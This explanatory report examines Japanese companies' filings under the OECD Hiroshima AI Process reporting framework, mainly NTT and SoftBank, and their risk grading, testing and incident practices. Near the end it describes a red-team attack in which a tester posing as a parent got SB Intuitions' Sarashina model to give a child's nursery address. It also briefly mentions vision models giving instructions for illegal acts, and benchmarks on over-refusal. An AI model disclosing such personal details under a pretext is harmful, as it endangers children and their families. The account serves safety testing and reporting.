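# Japanese companies' reports under the OECD Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

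## The G7 code, the OECD questionnaire and the Japanese companies that answered it

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a public questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs it at the request of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Participating organisations describe how they apply the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 published in 2023 for developers of advanced AI systems. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full on its website, under the organisation's name, as a report.

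The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, and 25 organisations answered it that year, in the first round. Nine were from Japan, more than from any other country. In May 2026 the OECD released a revised questionnaire, Version 2.0. By 30 November 2026 it had published 35 reports in the second round, eight of them from Japan. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

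### The code of conduct

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders instructed their ministers to hold talks on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) by the end of the year. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that intend to file, lists the possible subjects as governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use. The talks, named the Hiroshima AI Process, led to a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct with concrete actions to match them. The code appeared on 30 October 2023, the date on the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), and the G7 endorsed the whole package in December.

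The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It addresses developers of the most advanced systems. These include language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that produce text (also known as large language models, or LLMs). The G7 calls on such developers to take eleven actions, in proportion to the risk:

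1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks over the whole life of a system, including before its release.
2. After release, find and reduce weaknesses and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Publish what advanced systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among companies, governments, civil society and academia.
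5. Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, give users ways to recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
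10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some terms from the code recur in almost every report. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. The G7 gives it as an example of testing under action 1 and wants developers to publish its results under action 3. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. A reward programme pays outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses; the best-known form is the software industry's "bug bounty". Under action 2 the G7 suggests "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for such reports. Provenance marking, the subject of action 7, means labels, watermarks or signed data showing that content was made by AI.

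The G7 also names the risks that testing should cover, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, danger to health or critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. A company that builds very capable models can be expected to have something to report on all of these, while one that installs somebody else's model in a call centre has much less to report. This difference matters when comparing the Japanese answers.

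The code is not binding. Its usual verbs are "should" and "are encouraged", and the G7 presents it as guidance for use while governments work out more lasting rules. But in the same text the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools so that organisations would "stay accountable" for their commitments.

### How the OECD came to monitor it

Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, became responsible for keeping that promise. After a ministerial declaration in Trento on 15 March, a G7 working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries, including Japan, took part. They ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, research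 institutes and firms that audit AI systems. The G7 saw the results on 18 September and agreed on the final questions and operating rules at the end of the year.

At the launch in February 2025, OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to answer the questionnaire and set 15 April as the date for the first reports. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the same seven. All seven filed that April. The OECD's stated aim was "comparable information" on risk management, such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

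### The original questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* consists of 39 questions in seven parts. In its instructions to filers, the OECD estimated that answering them takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. Most questions are open-ended, so a company could write two lines or two pages, and the first-round reports vary in length.

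Part 1, on identifying and evaluating risks, matters most for judging a company's safety practice. The OECD first asks how the organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". It provides no scale, so two companies may mean different things by "high risk". The Japanese ministry, which reviewed the first-round answers for its guide, found that some organisations sort risks by severity, such as prohibited, high, medium and low, and others by subject, such as privacy or false information. Many also set thresholds, using their own scorecard or referring to laws and guidelines.

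In the third question, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they test a model or system before release, for example by red teaming, to judge its "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". It does not specify who does the testing, how many tests there are or what result would stop a release. The next question is whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. It is the only question in the questionnaire's Word version with a plain yes-or-no answer, and the ministry found that most filers answered yes.

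Two further questions in Part 1 deal with outsiders. In the first, the OECD asks whether a diverse set of stakeholders can use the company's channels for reporting weaknesses and incidents, and whether the company has "incentive programs" for responsible disclosure. In the second, it asks whether independent experts help to assess risks and whether third parties can submit reports. Each question combines several in one answer box, and the first also covers risk metrics. A company can fill in that box by describing its metrics without mentioning incentive programmes. An omission in a first-round report is therefore only weak evidence that the company has no such programme, because the person who wrote the answer may have addressed only the rest of the question.

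Part 2 is about risk management and information security. Its questions cover the steps a company takes against known risks, its use of secure test environments, data quality and harmful bias, copyright, privacy, and its response to problems after release. The question on security has five sub-questions, including one on who can access unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Companies often mention guardrails in this part. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks unwanted ones, such as a request for dangerous instructions or an answer that contains personal data.

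In Part 3, the OECD asks what a company publishes about its advanced systems: their capabilities and limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, the results of evaluations and red teaming, privacy policies and the sources of training data. Model developers commonly put much of this in a model card, a public document that describes a model's training, capabilities, limits and test results.

Part 4 covers internal governance and incident handling. The OECD asks whether staff receive training, whether the company keeps internal records of how it dealt with reported incidents, and how it shares information about weaknesses and misuse with others. It also asks about the company's general practice: "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" The OECD does not ask anywhere in the questionnaire how many incidents a company has had or for a description of one, and it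 does not define "incident". Each company decides what counts as an incident and can complete all 39 answers without mentioning one.

The remaining parts are shorter. Part 5 has two questions, one on telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and one on provenance marking. Part 6 covers research and investment in AI safety and related fields. In Part 7, companies describe their contribution to society, including digital education and support for the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. Parts 6 and 7 together have eight of the 39 questions. Answers to these can be long but contain little about how a company tests its products.

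### What the OECD checks, and what a listing means

Under the original rules, the OECD Secretariat checked that the organisation came from an eligible country, that it had answered every question, and that the links in its answers worked. Eligible countries are those that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related intergovernmental group, or that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Secretariat would not "assess or verify the substance of submissions". In the disclaimer now above the list of reports, the OECD goes further and says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and the organisation that files a report is solely responsible for its accuracy.

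Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under what the OECD calls the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Brand. The listing is not an endorsement of a company's practices or systems, or a certificate that the company complies with the code.

Under the rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it is found to have knowingly given false information or acted inconsistently with its own report. Since the OECD does not check the substance of the reports, someone else would have to discover the discrepancy first. A report is best read as a company's signed public statement about itself. It is good evidence of what the company is willing to be held to, but much weaker evidence of what its engineers do.

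### Version 2.0

The OECD launched Version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 at an event in Paris, during the French G7 presidency, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version is intended to extend the framework beyond large model developers to AI developers and deployers more broadly, especially small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026). Organisations can file at any time, and the OECD's next analysis will include those that filed by 1 September 2026.

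The seven parts remain, but the form inside them is new. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* a filer first declares its role and may tick more than one:

- A model developer designs, builds and trains AI models.
- An application developer builds a product or service around a model and makes it available to others. One common product is a retrieval system, in which a language model draws its answers from a connected store of documents (the technical name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).
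- A deployer puts an AI application to use in its own operations.

The questionnaire also has a box for other roles and an optional box for the organisation's size. Each of the 31 numbered questions has a note listing the roles for which the OECD recommends it. The question on sources of training data, for example, is meant mainly for model developers. These notes solve a problem from the first round, when a company that trained no models still had to write something about its model weights.

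Most questions now open with boxes to tick, followed by a field for explanation. On identifying risks, a company chooses from about twenty practices, including internal red teaming, red teaming by independent third parties, public benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) and automated monitoring. The ticks may make the reports easier to compare but less detailed. They also need careful reading. For example, the question about incentives for disclosing risks has seven named options, including "Internal incentives and culture", but only a tick for paid rewards shows that a company pays for reports of weaknesses. A company can also tick "Not applicable" without explaining why.

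The OECD added several subjects. Filers must now explain at what point a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" if nobody reduces it, or describe how they judge severe risks without formal thresholds. They must also say who decides whether to release a system, on what evidence and with whose approval, which is more specific than any question about release in the original. The OECD now asks whether a company develops or deploys AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence and can use tools. It also asks which controls the company applies to them, such as limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs. Other new items cover testing in under-represented languages, the involvement of national AI safety institutes, and whether the company publishes statistics about how people use its AI. Filers can report the staff time and yearly cost of compliance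 work in an optional field.

The OECD also removed other questions or folded them into broader ones. There is no longer a direct question about public reporting of incidents. Public sharing is now one of four boxes under a question about sharing "relevant information" on risks, incidents or weaknesses. A company must add what type of information it shares, but it can truthfully tick "Publicly" without having published anything about an incident. The separate question on how test results lead to corrective action is gone, and a question about projects with public benefits has replaced the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals. On training data, "data quality and fairness" has replaced "harmful bias", and the word "bias" does not appear in any of the new questions.

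### Who filed, and when

The OECD's list included eleven Japanese organisations on 30 November 2026. NTT, KDDI and SoftBank are telecommunications companies. NEC and Fujitsu sell information technology to businesses and governments, Hitachi is an industrial group, and Rakuten runs online shopping and other consumer services. Preferred Networks and ABEJA are smaller companies that specialise in AI. Ubie, a health-technology company, and Cognisant joined in 2026.

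| Company | First round: date on the list | Second round: reporting period | Second round: date on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | 11 April 2025 | Q2 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | none | none |
| NEC | 15 April 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | none | none |
| KDDI | 18 April 2025 | Q2 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Fujitsu | 22 April 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
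| Rakuten | 23 April 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Hitachi | 13 November 2025 | Q2 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| ABEJA | 18 November 2025 | none | none |
| Ubie | none | Q2 2026 | 2 October 2026 |
| Cognisant | none | Q4 2026 | 10 November 2026 |

The exact days on the list are uncertain. The list dates the report by NTT (2025) to 11 April 2025 and the one by KDDI (2025) to 18 April, but the original files are both dated 22 April. The list may give the day each company submitted its answers. The month is reliable, since *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also dates the publication of the first 19 responses to April 2025.

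In the second round, 31 of the 35 entries are dated 2 October 2026, apparently the day the OECD put them online together, not the day any company filed. The reporting period is probably a better guide to when companies filed. It suggests that NTT, KDDI, Hitachi and Ubie answered within about a month of the launch of Version 2.0, and that Rakuten, NEC and Fujitsu followed over the summer.

Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 first-round reports and US organisations filed seven. Canada and Germany had two apiece, while Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea had a single report each. In the second round, France has the most reports, with ten, up from none. Japan has eight, the United States seven, Canada four and South Korea two, while Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania have one each. The seven companies that had pledged before the questionnaire opened account for much of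 Japan's lead in the first year.

The OECD's study of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), covers 20 submissions, including seven of the nine Japanese reports. Hitachi and ABEJA filed too late to be included. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page nevertheless describes the study as an analysis of all 25 submissions.

Six of the nine Japanese companies from the first round filed again. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had no second report on the list at the end of November 2026, although OECD (2026) had named them in May among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use Version 2.0. NTT and Hitachi filed although they were not named among those organisations. Under the original rules, an organisation that did not report at least once every twelve months risked removal from the brand page. The OECD's announcements of Version 2.0 only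 invite yearly updates. The twelve months ended in April 2026 for SoftBank and Preferred Networks, before the new questionnaire existed, and on 18 November for ABEJA.

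## NTT: a group-wide checklist and an unclear account of its own models

NTT is a telecommunications group with about 340,000 employees and operations in more than 70 countries. Its holding company filed one report for the whole group, so the answers have to cover mobile networks, data centres, consulting and a research laboratory that builds language models. NTT explains clearly how it sorts AI projects by risk. It gives less detail on testing, and it often does not say which of its AI systems an answer describes.

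The company had joined the OECD-led task force that designed the reporting framework, as NTT's Muneki Nemoto explains in a handbook for future filers by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*. Nemoto had taken part in the task force's discussions since 2024, according to the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). Unfamiliarity with the questionnaire is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in NTT's answers.

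### Two versions of the first report

The report exists in two versions. The original file by NTT (2025) is dated 22 April 2025 and uses the company's old name, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone Corporation. The version now on the OECD's website, NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), has an earlier date, 11 April 2025, but uses the newer name NTT, Inc. The company adopted that name only on 1 July 2025, according to its annual securities report, NTT's *有価証券報告書* (2026). Ema and colleagues record that NTT submitted an update in September 2025, which is most likely the current version. Its answer on security still has the Japanese word for "addition" at the top. The OECD's page has no note that the wording is later than the date shown.

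Most answers are the same in both versions. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Original text, April 2025 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring risk | Customers' reports of incidents and malfunctions guide improvements in each project | NTT assesses each project with a standard check sheet; the risk definitions draw on the EU's AI Act and Japan's AI guidelines for business |
| Steps against risk | An AI risk management office sets guidelines for assessing each use in advance | Global guidelines list risks and countermeasures for each stage of a project; NTT reassesses a project if its details change |
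| Testing in secure environments | Staff run basic functional tests on retrieval systems | Testing takes place in an environment separate from the commercial one |
| Sharing information on incidents and misuse | Within the group, through policies and committee meetings | With government, industry, universities and other AI providers "as appropriate" |

The new answers mostly fit the questions better. In April, for example, NTT's answer to the question about secure test environments did not mention any environment. But NTT also deleted its only statement that customers' incident reports lead to improvements. Every measure that NTT described as planned in April is still described as planned in the current text.

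### Three risk levels and one checklist

NTT classifies AI risks as unacceptable (also called "prohibited"), high or limited. The level depends on the use, so the same language model can be a limited risk in one project and a high risk in another. Staff identify each project's risks with a group-wide checklist. NTT does not reproduce the checklist in its report, and the only contents it mentions are privacy violations and the inappropriate use of personal information. The report also gives no example of a use at any level and does not state how many projects fall into each.

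A fuller account of the procedure is in NTT's *Our Policy and Approach*, a page on the company's website. Two people assess every project: its own manager and the AI risk management officer of the group company concerned. Their duties then depend on the level:

- **Prohibited:** the project manager reviews and changes the way the project uses AI, and the officer "strongly recommends a review of the project".
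- **High:** the project manager takes measures to reduce the risk. The officer holds interviews according to set guidelines and follows up on the measures.
- **Limited:** the project manager handles the risk, and the officer checks on this periodically.

The word "prohibited" is too strong for this procedure. The officer makes a recommendation and the manager redesigns the project, but NTT does not say that either of them can stop it. A redesign may have the same effect as a prohibition if it removes the prohibited use, but NTT does not explain who decides if the manager disagrees with the officer.

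The group's idea of risk is also narrower than the G7's. NTT (2024) gave two examples when it introduced the three levels in June 2024: social criticism for inappropriate uses of AI and fines for breaking the law. These are risks to the company, although harm to other people will often be the cause. In the OECD report, NTT adds that ethics and social acceptability matter as well as legal compliance. It does not mention the extreme dangers on the G7's list, such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves. That omission is reasonable for a project that lets a customer's staff search their own documents, but it leaves unclear whether anyone has looked for such dangers in a language model that NTT itself has trained.

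The June 2024 announcement also shows that the main parts of the system were about ten months old when NTT filed. Along with the risk levels and the double assessment, NTT had created the post of co-chief AI officer, responsible for promoting the appropriate use of AI and dealing with its risks. An AI Governance Office supports the co-chief AI officers, maintains the group's rules and monitors the group companies. NTT doesn't mention the co-chief AI officers in either version of its report, but it does refer to an "AI risk management office", which may be the AI Governance Office under another name.

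### Rules in the group companies

The holding company supplies the risk definitions and the assessment procedure, and each service provider in the group "creates and applies specific rules" within them. The OECD report covers only the group level, so it does not include the rules for any particular product.

NTT DATA, the group's IT services company, set up its own AI governance office in April 2023, more than a year before the holding company did. It has an AI risk management policy and internal guidelines that treat the development, provision and use of generative AI separately. Its governance staff help assess individual projects, and a board of outside experts from universities and research institutions discusses how to reduce the risks of some of them. NTT's answer on outside expertise in the group's report covers only international discussions, industry groups and academic exchanges.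 At least one group company has a stronger practice than the group reported, so an omission from the report is weak evidence that the companies lack a practice.

The rules may not be working at every group company. NTT has set a target of 100% implementation of its AI risk management system for fiscal 2026, covering group companies in Japan and abroad. It gives no result for fiscal 2025, so readers cannot tell how many companies had working rules when NTT wrote that each of them applies its own.

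### Testing before release

In its answer on testing, NTT says it seeks third-party red teaming for language models that the general public uses. For retrieval systems inside a particular organisation, its own teams check that the system works and is ready for use. This makes some sense, since anyone can try to misuse a public chatbot, while an internal search tool has known users and a limited set of documents.

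"Seek" could mean that NTT always commissions outside tests or only that it tries to arrange them. The company does not identify a tester, a test or a tested product. It gives no results and does not say what result would delay a release.

Elsewhere in the April text, NTT writes that its checks on retrieval systems focus on whether the system finds the right material and whether its answers are faithful to it. For the language models it provides, NTT changes details such as gender, age or race in the input and confirms that the output is not biased. This is the most concrete test in the report, but another laboratory could not repeat it because NTT does not publish the inputs, the number of trials or how large a difference in output would count as bias.

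If tests reveal hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, NTT says it warns users about them in advance and restricts what the system does. It also says it evaluates widely available guardrail products to prevent misuse and adds those it finds effective. It gives customers the test results for retrieval systems, but the public does not see them.

NTT sells businesses a language model that they can run on their own computers, and this model fits neither half of the answer. The general public does not use it, and it is not a retrieval system unless someone connects it to a store of documents.

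### Incidents: present practice and plans

NTT says it uses incident reports to identify risks. It keeps internal records of reported incidents, with details of the risk and a root-cause analysis, and uses them to prevent similar incidents. It monitors retrieval systems and responds to incidents after release, and it updates group policy after significant AI incidents.

Three other measures were only plans in April 2025, and the current text describes them in the same way:

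- a help desk for each retrieval project, to which people could report malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- monitoring of the logs of inputs and outputs, with action against inappropriate ones as needed;
- meetings at which group companies would share cases of incidents and detected risks.

NTT is even less definite about regularly checking released retrieval systems and having outsiders look for weaknesses after a project has started, promising only to consider whether these steps are necessary.

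These plans affect how useful the existing records are, because a company can analyse the causes of an incident only if it learns of the incident. Until NTT has project help desks and log monitoring, it presumably depends on customers or its own staff to notice and report faults, so the records would omit any fault that nobody reports.

In one answer in the April text, NTT writes that it shares incident cases within the group through committee meetings. In the next, it writes that it plans to share them through liaison meetings. The two answers contradict each other unless they refer to different kinds of meeting. NTT removed the first statement in the revision, so the current text contains only the plan for sharing within the group, along with a new and very general claim about sharing with government, industry and universities.

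The OECD also asks whether the company reports incident-related information publicly, but NTT does not answer this. NTT recognises that reward programmes could help to find weaknesses in large consumer services, but it has not introduced any because it mainly serves other businesses. The company has since set a target of zero "major AI-related incidents" for fiscal 2026, on the same page as its target for implementation. It does not define "major" on that page or state how many it had in fiscal 2025.

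### Which systems do the answers describe?

The difficulty is clearest in NTT's answer about protecting model weights. The company says its systems "integrate with existing foundation models and RAG systems" (foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build products). It adds that it does not currently carry out "additional training or fine-tuning on these models" (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task). From this answer alone, NTT would seem to install models made by others.

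Two other answers, however, suggest that NTT does more than install finished models, because a company that only did that would have no training data to filter or keep confidential. On data quality, NTT says it uses blacklists and manual checks to exclude material from piracy sites and other problematic sources "for the LLMs we provide". On the sources of training data, it says it manages the quality of its data but does not disclose the information.

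NTT does train a language model, tsuzumi, which it announced in 2023 and began selling in March 2024, more than a year before the report. In its December brochure *Advancing AI With Trust and Integrity* (2024), NTT recommends small models like tsuzumi, partly because developers can train them on carefully selected data. NTT (2025) announced the sale of a successor, tsuzumi 2, from 20 October 2025. According to NTT (2026), customers mainly run it on their own premises or in private clouds, where they can process sensitive documents.

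NTT does not name tsuzumi in either version of the OECD report. The closest reference is in its answers on the environment and on the benefits of AI, where it mentions research on "extremely lightweight models" with high performance in Japanese.

The most natural way to reconcile the answers is to read "these models" as other companies' models, which NTT connects to customers' documents. This reading makes both statements true and fits the surrounding answer, much of which is about retrieval systems. But it would also mean that NTT answered the question about model weights mainly for models it did not create. Its only account of how it protects tsuzumi's weights would then be a general statement that it restricts access to trained models and datasets.

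Alternatively, the "existing" models could include tsuzumi. In that case, the laboratory filtered the data and trained the model, and the service teams now use it without further training. This is harder to believe, because NTT advertises tsuzumi as easy to adapt through tuning. Different departments may also have answered for their own products without anyone reconciling the results. That could hold alongside either of the other explanations, and the conflicting answers about sharing incident cases make it more plausible.

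The September update left the matter unsettled. NTT reworded the answer on model weights but kept the statement about additional training. It put tsuzumi 2 on sale about a month later.

NTT says it filters the training data of at least one language model that it provides, but it keeps the details confidential. The bias test probably applies to the same model or models, since NTT describes it in the same answer. The sentence about additional training does not show that NTT trains no models, and the report does not show that outside experts have red-teamed tsuzumi.

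NTT is more specific in *プロンプトインジェクションに対する取組* (2025), a set of slides about prompt injection for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a model's input to make it misbehave. The slides, dated 9 October 2025, describe safety work at three stages of tsuzumi's development. NTT first removes problematic and duplicate text from the training data. It then trains the model on examples of suitable answers, and finally on comparisons between better and worse ones. The company found the amount and quality of data in the last stage particularly important.

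In the same slides, NTT names AnswerCarefully, a safety benchmark for Japanese language models. A chart compares tsuzumi 2 with six other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on subjects such as bias, misuse, information leaks and misinformation. The slides came out after both versions of the OECD report, so the report could hardly have included this comparison. But the first tsuzumi had been on sale for a year by the time of the report, and NTT could have named that model and described its tests in similar detail.

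### After the first report

NTT filed a second report in 2026, under Version 2.0.

The company's website has some evidence about the earlier plans. In 2025 NTT was still "working towards" educational materials for the whole group. In *Our Policy and Approach*, NTT now describes common content for teaching every employee about AI risks. It also says the cases it learns from include incidents inside and outside the group, but it does not mention the planned meetings for sharing them. The page contains nothing about help desks for individual projects or the monitoring of input and output logs.

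## SoftBank: four risk levels and a statement that no incident had occurred

SoftBank Corp. describes a procedure much like NTT's, in which staff grade each AI project, complete a checklist and discuss the result before release. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), SoftBank says, more firmly than NTT does, that it does not release a commercial service that fails its quality checks and that it has had no incidents.

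SoftBank Corp. is easy to confuse with its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group Corp. The parent established a separate AI Governance Working Group in April 2024, according to SoftBank Group's *Responsible AI*. SoftBank Corp. set up its own AI Ethics Committee in the same month. SoftBank Corp.'s subsidiary SB Intuitions leads the development of its Sarashina language models, as SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver* (2025) explains. SoftBank Corp. mentions neither SB Intuitions nor Sarashina in its answers to the OECD, apart from one link to SB Intuitions' blog.

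### Grading on two axes

SoftBank grades AI projects as prohibited, high, mid or low risk. The first axis is the type of use. Staff compare the project with the categories in the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and strictly regulates others. They also check whether the project is in a sector that Japanese government guidelines treat as high-risk: government, finance, energy, transport, telecommunications, broadcasting or healthcare.

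The second axis is the company's own criteria, including number of users and revenue. Staff use projected figures instead of current ones, which is sensible because a new service may have hardly any users. They follow written guidelines so that departments grade consistently, and a central unit reassesses certain risks.

SoftBank does not publish the thresholds for users or revenue, or explain how the two axes combine. Revenue is an odd measure of danger because, although it may indicate how widely people use a service, it also reflects what the company stands to lose. A small service outside the listed sectors could seriously harm one person and still have a low grade on both axes. SoftBank separately assesses the severity and impact of each risk, which might identify such a case, but it does not say whether that assessment can change the grade.

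### An invented service, from planning to monitoring

Suppose SoftBank were developing a chatbot that asks clinic patients about their symptoms and writes a summary for the doctor. This service is invented, and so are its figures: 5,000 patients in the first year and two million after three years. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Grading.** Healthcare is on the list of high-risk sectors. On the second axis, staff enter two million users, not 5,000. Assume that the result is "high".
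2. **Checklist.** During planning, the team uses a checklist to identify risks. The chatbot might leave chest pain out of a summary, for example, or show one patient's answers to another. The team then judges how severe each risk is.
3. **Review meeting.** Before release, SoftBank checks the service for security weaknesses and the team submits its checklist. Staff responsible for security, data, legal matters, intellectual property and AI ethics discuss the project.
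4. **Executive review.** Because the grade is high, executives take part in a review meeting and have to confirm the assessment. They can ask lawyers for an opinion.
5. **Quality assurance.** The chatbot must meet SoftBank's standards for commercial services. If it does not, SoftBank does not release it.
6. **Monitoring.** After release, review meetings take place every few months.

A project with a low grade would skip the executive review. SoftBank does not say what happens to a prohibited project, although the name implies that the project is stopped.

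The rule in step 5 is stronger than NTT's procedure, in which an officer recommends changes. But its effect depends on standards that SoftBank does not disclose. Nobody outside the company can tell how many summaries without the chest pain would be too many, or whether SoftBank has ever held back a service under this rule. The meetings in step 6, held every few months, can consider problems that somebody has already noticed, but they are a slow way to discover new ones.

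*AI Ethics and Governance*, on SoftBank's website, lists the same four levels and describes the checks in more detail. For important decisions, staff verify whether a person can review or change what the AI does, according to the level of risk. The department in charge regularly reviews the safeguards, and the IT Strategy Division, which is responsible for AI governance, monitors them periodically.

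SoftBank has also obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent organisation examined how the company manages the AI system behind TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares data to improve the answers of generative AI. The certificate is better evidence than SoftBank's own description, but it covers the management of one service and provides little evidence about the safety of Sarashina.

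### The AI Ethics Committee

SoftBank mentions its AI Ethics Committee in eight answers to the OECD, five of which contain nearly the same sentence. The committee consists of employees and outside experts who advise on internal rules and look at "sampled cases", so it evidently does not examine every project.

SoftBank originally planned a larger role for this body. In February 2024, the company told investors that it was creating an "AI Governance Committee" to provide "check functions", and that it wanted experts from abroad and from other industries (*Q&A at ESG Briefing Session*, 2024). SoftBank now describes the body, which it established that April under its present name, as an advisory board. A senior director of the division that handles digital governance chairs it. The Chief AI Governance Officer, who is also the company's chief risk officer and chief information security officer,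 makes the decisions on AI governance.

The outside members can therefore question a project but have no vote on its release. Their influence depends on which cases they see and whether managers take their advice. SoftBank does not publish the committee's opinions or the number of cases it has considered.

### Testing, and what goes back into training

SoftBank describes a cycle for testing and improving language models. The company defines categories of risk, prepares a fixed set of adversarial questions for each, and evaluates the model's answers to find the categories in which they are poor. Testers then attack the model further in those categories, and the safety team uses the results to create training data. The company combines manual attacks with automated benchmarks for harmful content, bias and invasion of privacy.

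Fixed questions allow a fair comparison between one version of a model and the next. But a model can improve on familiar questions without becoming safer in general, so the manual attacks are also needed. SoftBank applies this method to "projects involving AI red-teaming" but does not name the projects or report any scores or the number of questions.

The company bases its safety evaluation on two published works, Do-Not-Answer and XSTest. Do-Not-Answer is a collection of questions that a model should refuse. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), which uses its categories for the Japanese benchmark of the same name, lists five risk areas, 12 types of harm and 61 specific harms. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the set is meant to find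 excessive caution as well as unsafe compliance.

### What SB Intuitions has published

SoftBank told the OECD that its public documentation includes details and results of safety evaluations. It also cited its model cards for publicly available models. Two model cards from SB Intuitions contain no safety evaluation results.

The first card, SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B*, covers a model with about three billion parameters and gives its scores for question answering, mathematics and programming. SB Intuitions warns that the model may produce biased or objectionable text because the company has not yet tuned it to follow instructions. The second card, *Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B*, covers a model that also takes images. The company says more bluntly that this model "has limited safety training" and that developers should tune it with safety in mind before they use it. These warnings are useful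 to developers, but they don't include test results.

The first card gives more information about training data than the report does. When the OECD asked about the sources of that data, SoftBank replied that it discloses part of its safety evaluation data. SB Intuitions states on the card that it trained the model first on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of Japanese, English and computer code from the web, and then on synthetic data for mathematics and programming.

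SoftBank linked to safety data from the Japanese Safety Boundary Test. *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト* (Kurosawa, Takayama, Wataoka and colleagues, 2025) introduces the test, which checks whether models refuse too much or too little in Japanese. For example, a request for help robbing a bank is unsafe, but the same request about a bank in a video game is harmless. The test has 120 cases, with a safe and an unsafe version for each combination of 12 risk categories and five prompt types. An AI model graded the answers from 0 to 3. Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average, 2.51, and the lowest was 2.06.

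None of the eight was a Sarashina model, so SoftBank's link leads to a real test with published results, but not to evidence about its own product. The grading was also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic grades matched those of human graders at 0.55, and the human graders matched one another at 0.53. After the researchers corrected the grading instructions, GPT-4o's average rose to 2.67 for the same kind of test.

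They also point out that developers can disagree about the right answer. Their test allows a model to discuss dangerous acts in fiction, but under AnswerCarefully a model should refuse a question about hunting a monster in a video game. SB Intuitions uses both benchmarks, so a model may lose marks on one for behaviour that the other accepts.

The most detailed accounts of SB Intuitions' testing came after the report. In a July 2025 slide presentation, Koki Wataoka, who leads the company's Responsible AI team, reported that more than 20 people attack the models every day, working through a grid of more than 500 risks and more than 30 styles of attack (Wataoka, 2025). In one successful attack, someone posing as a parent who had lost their phone sent a message full of typing errors, saying they needed the address of their child's nursery. Sarashina gave an address. The team wrote a refusal to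 replace that answer and added the refusal to the training data.

Wataoka acknowledged that answers are hard to judge. When an annotator asked whether it was safe for the model to recommend a doctor to someone who suspected hay fever, Wataoka decided that it was, under the team's written rules for the model, but added that "no one can decide if my answer is correct". His slides also include examples of a vision model giving instructions for illegal acts during testing. The team was revising its training data in response.

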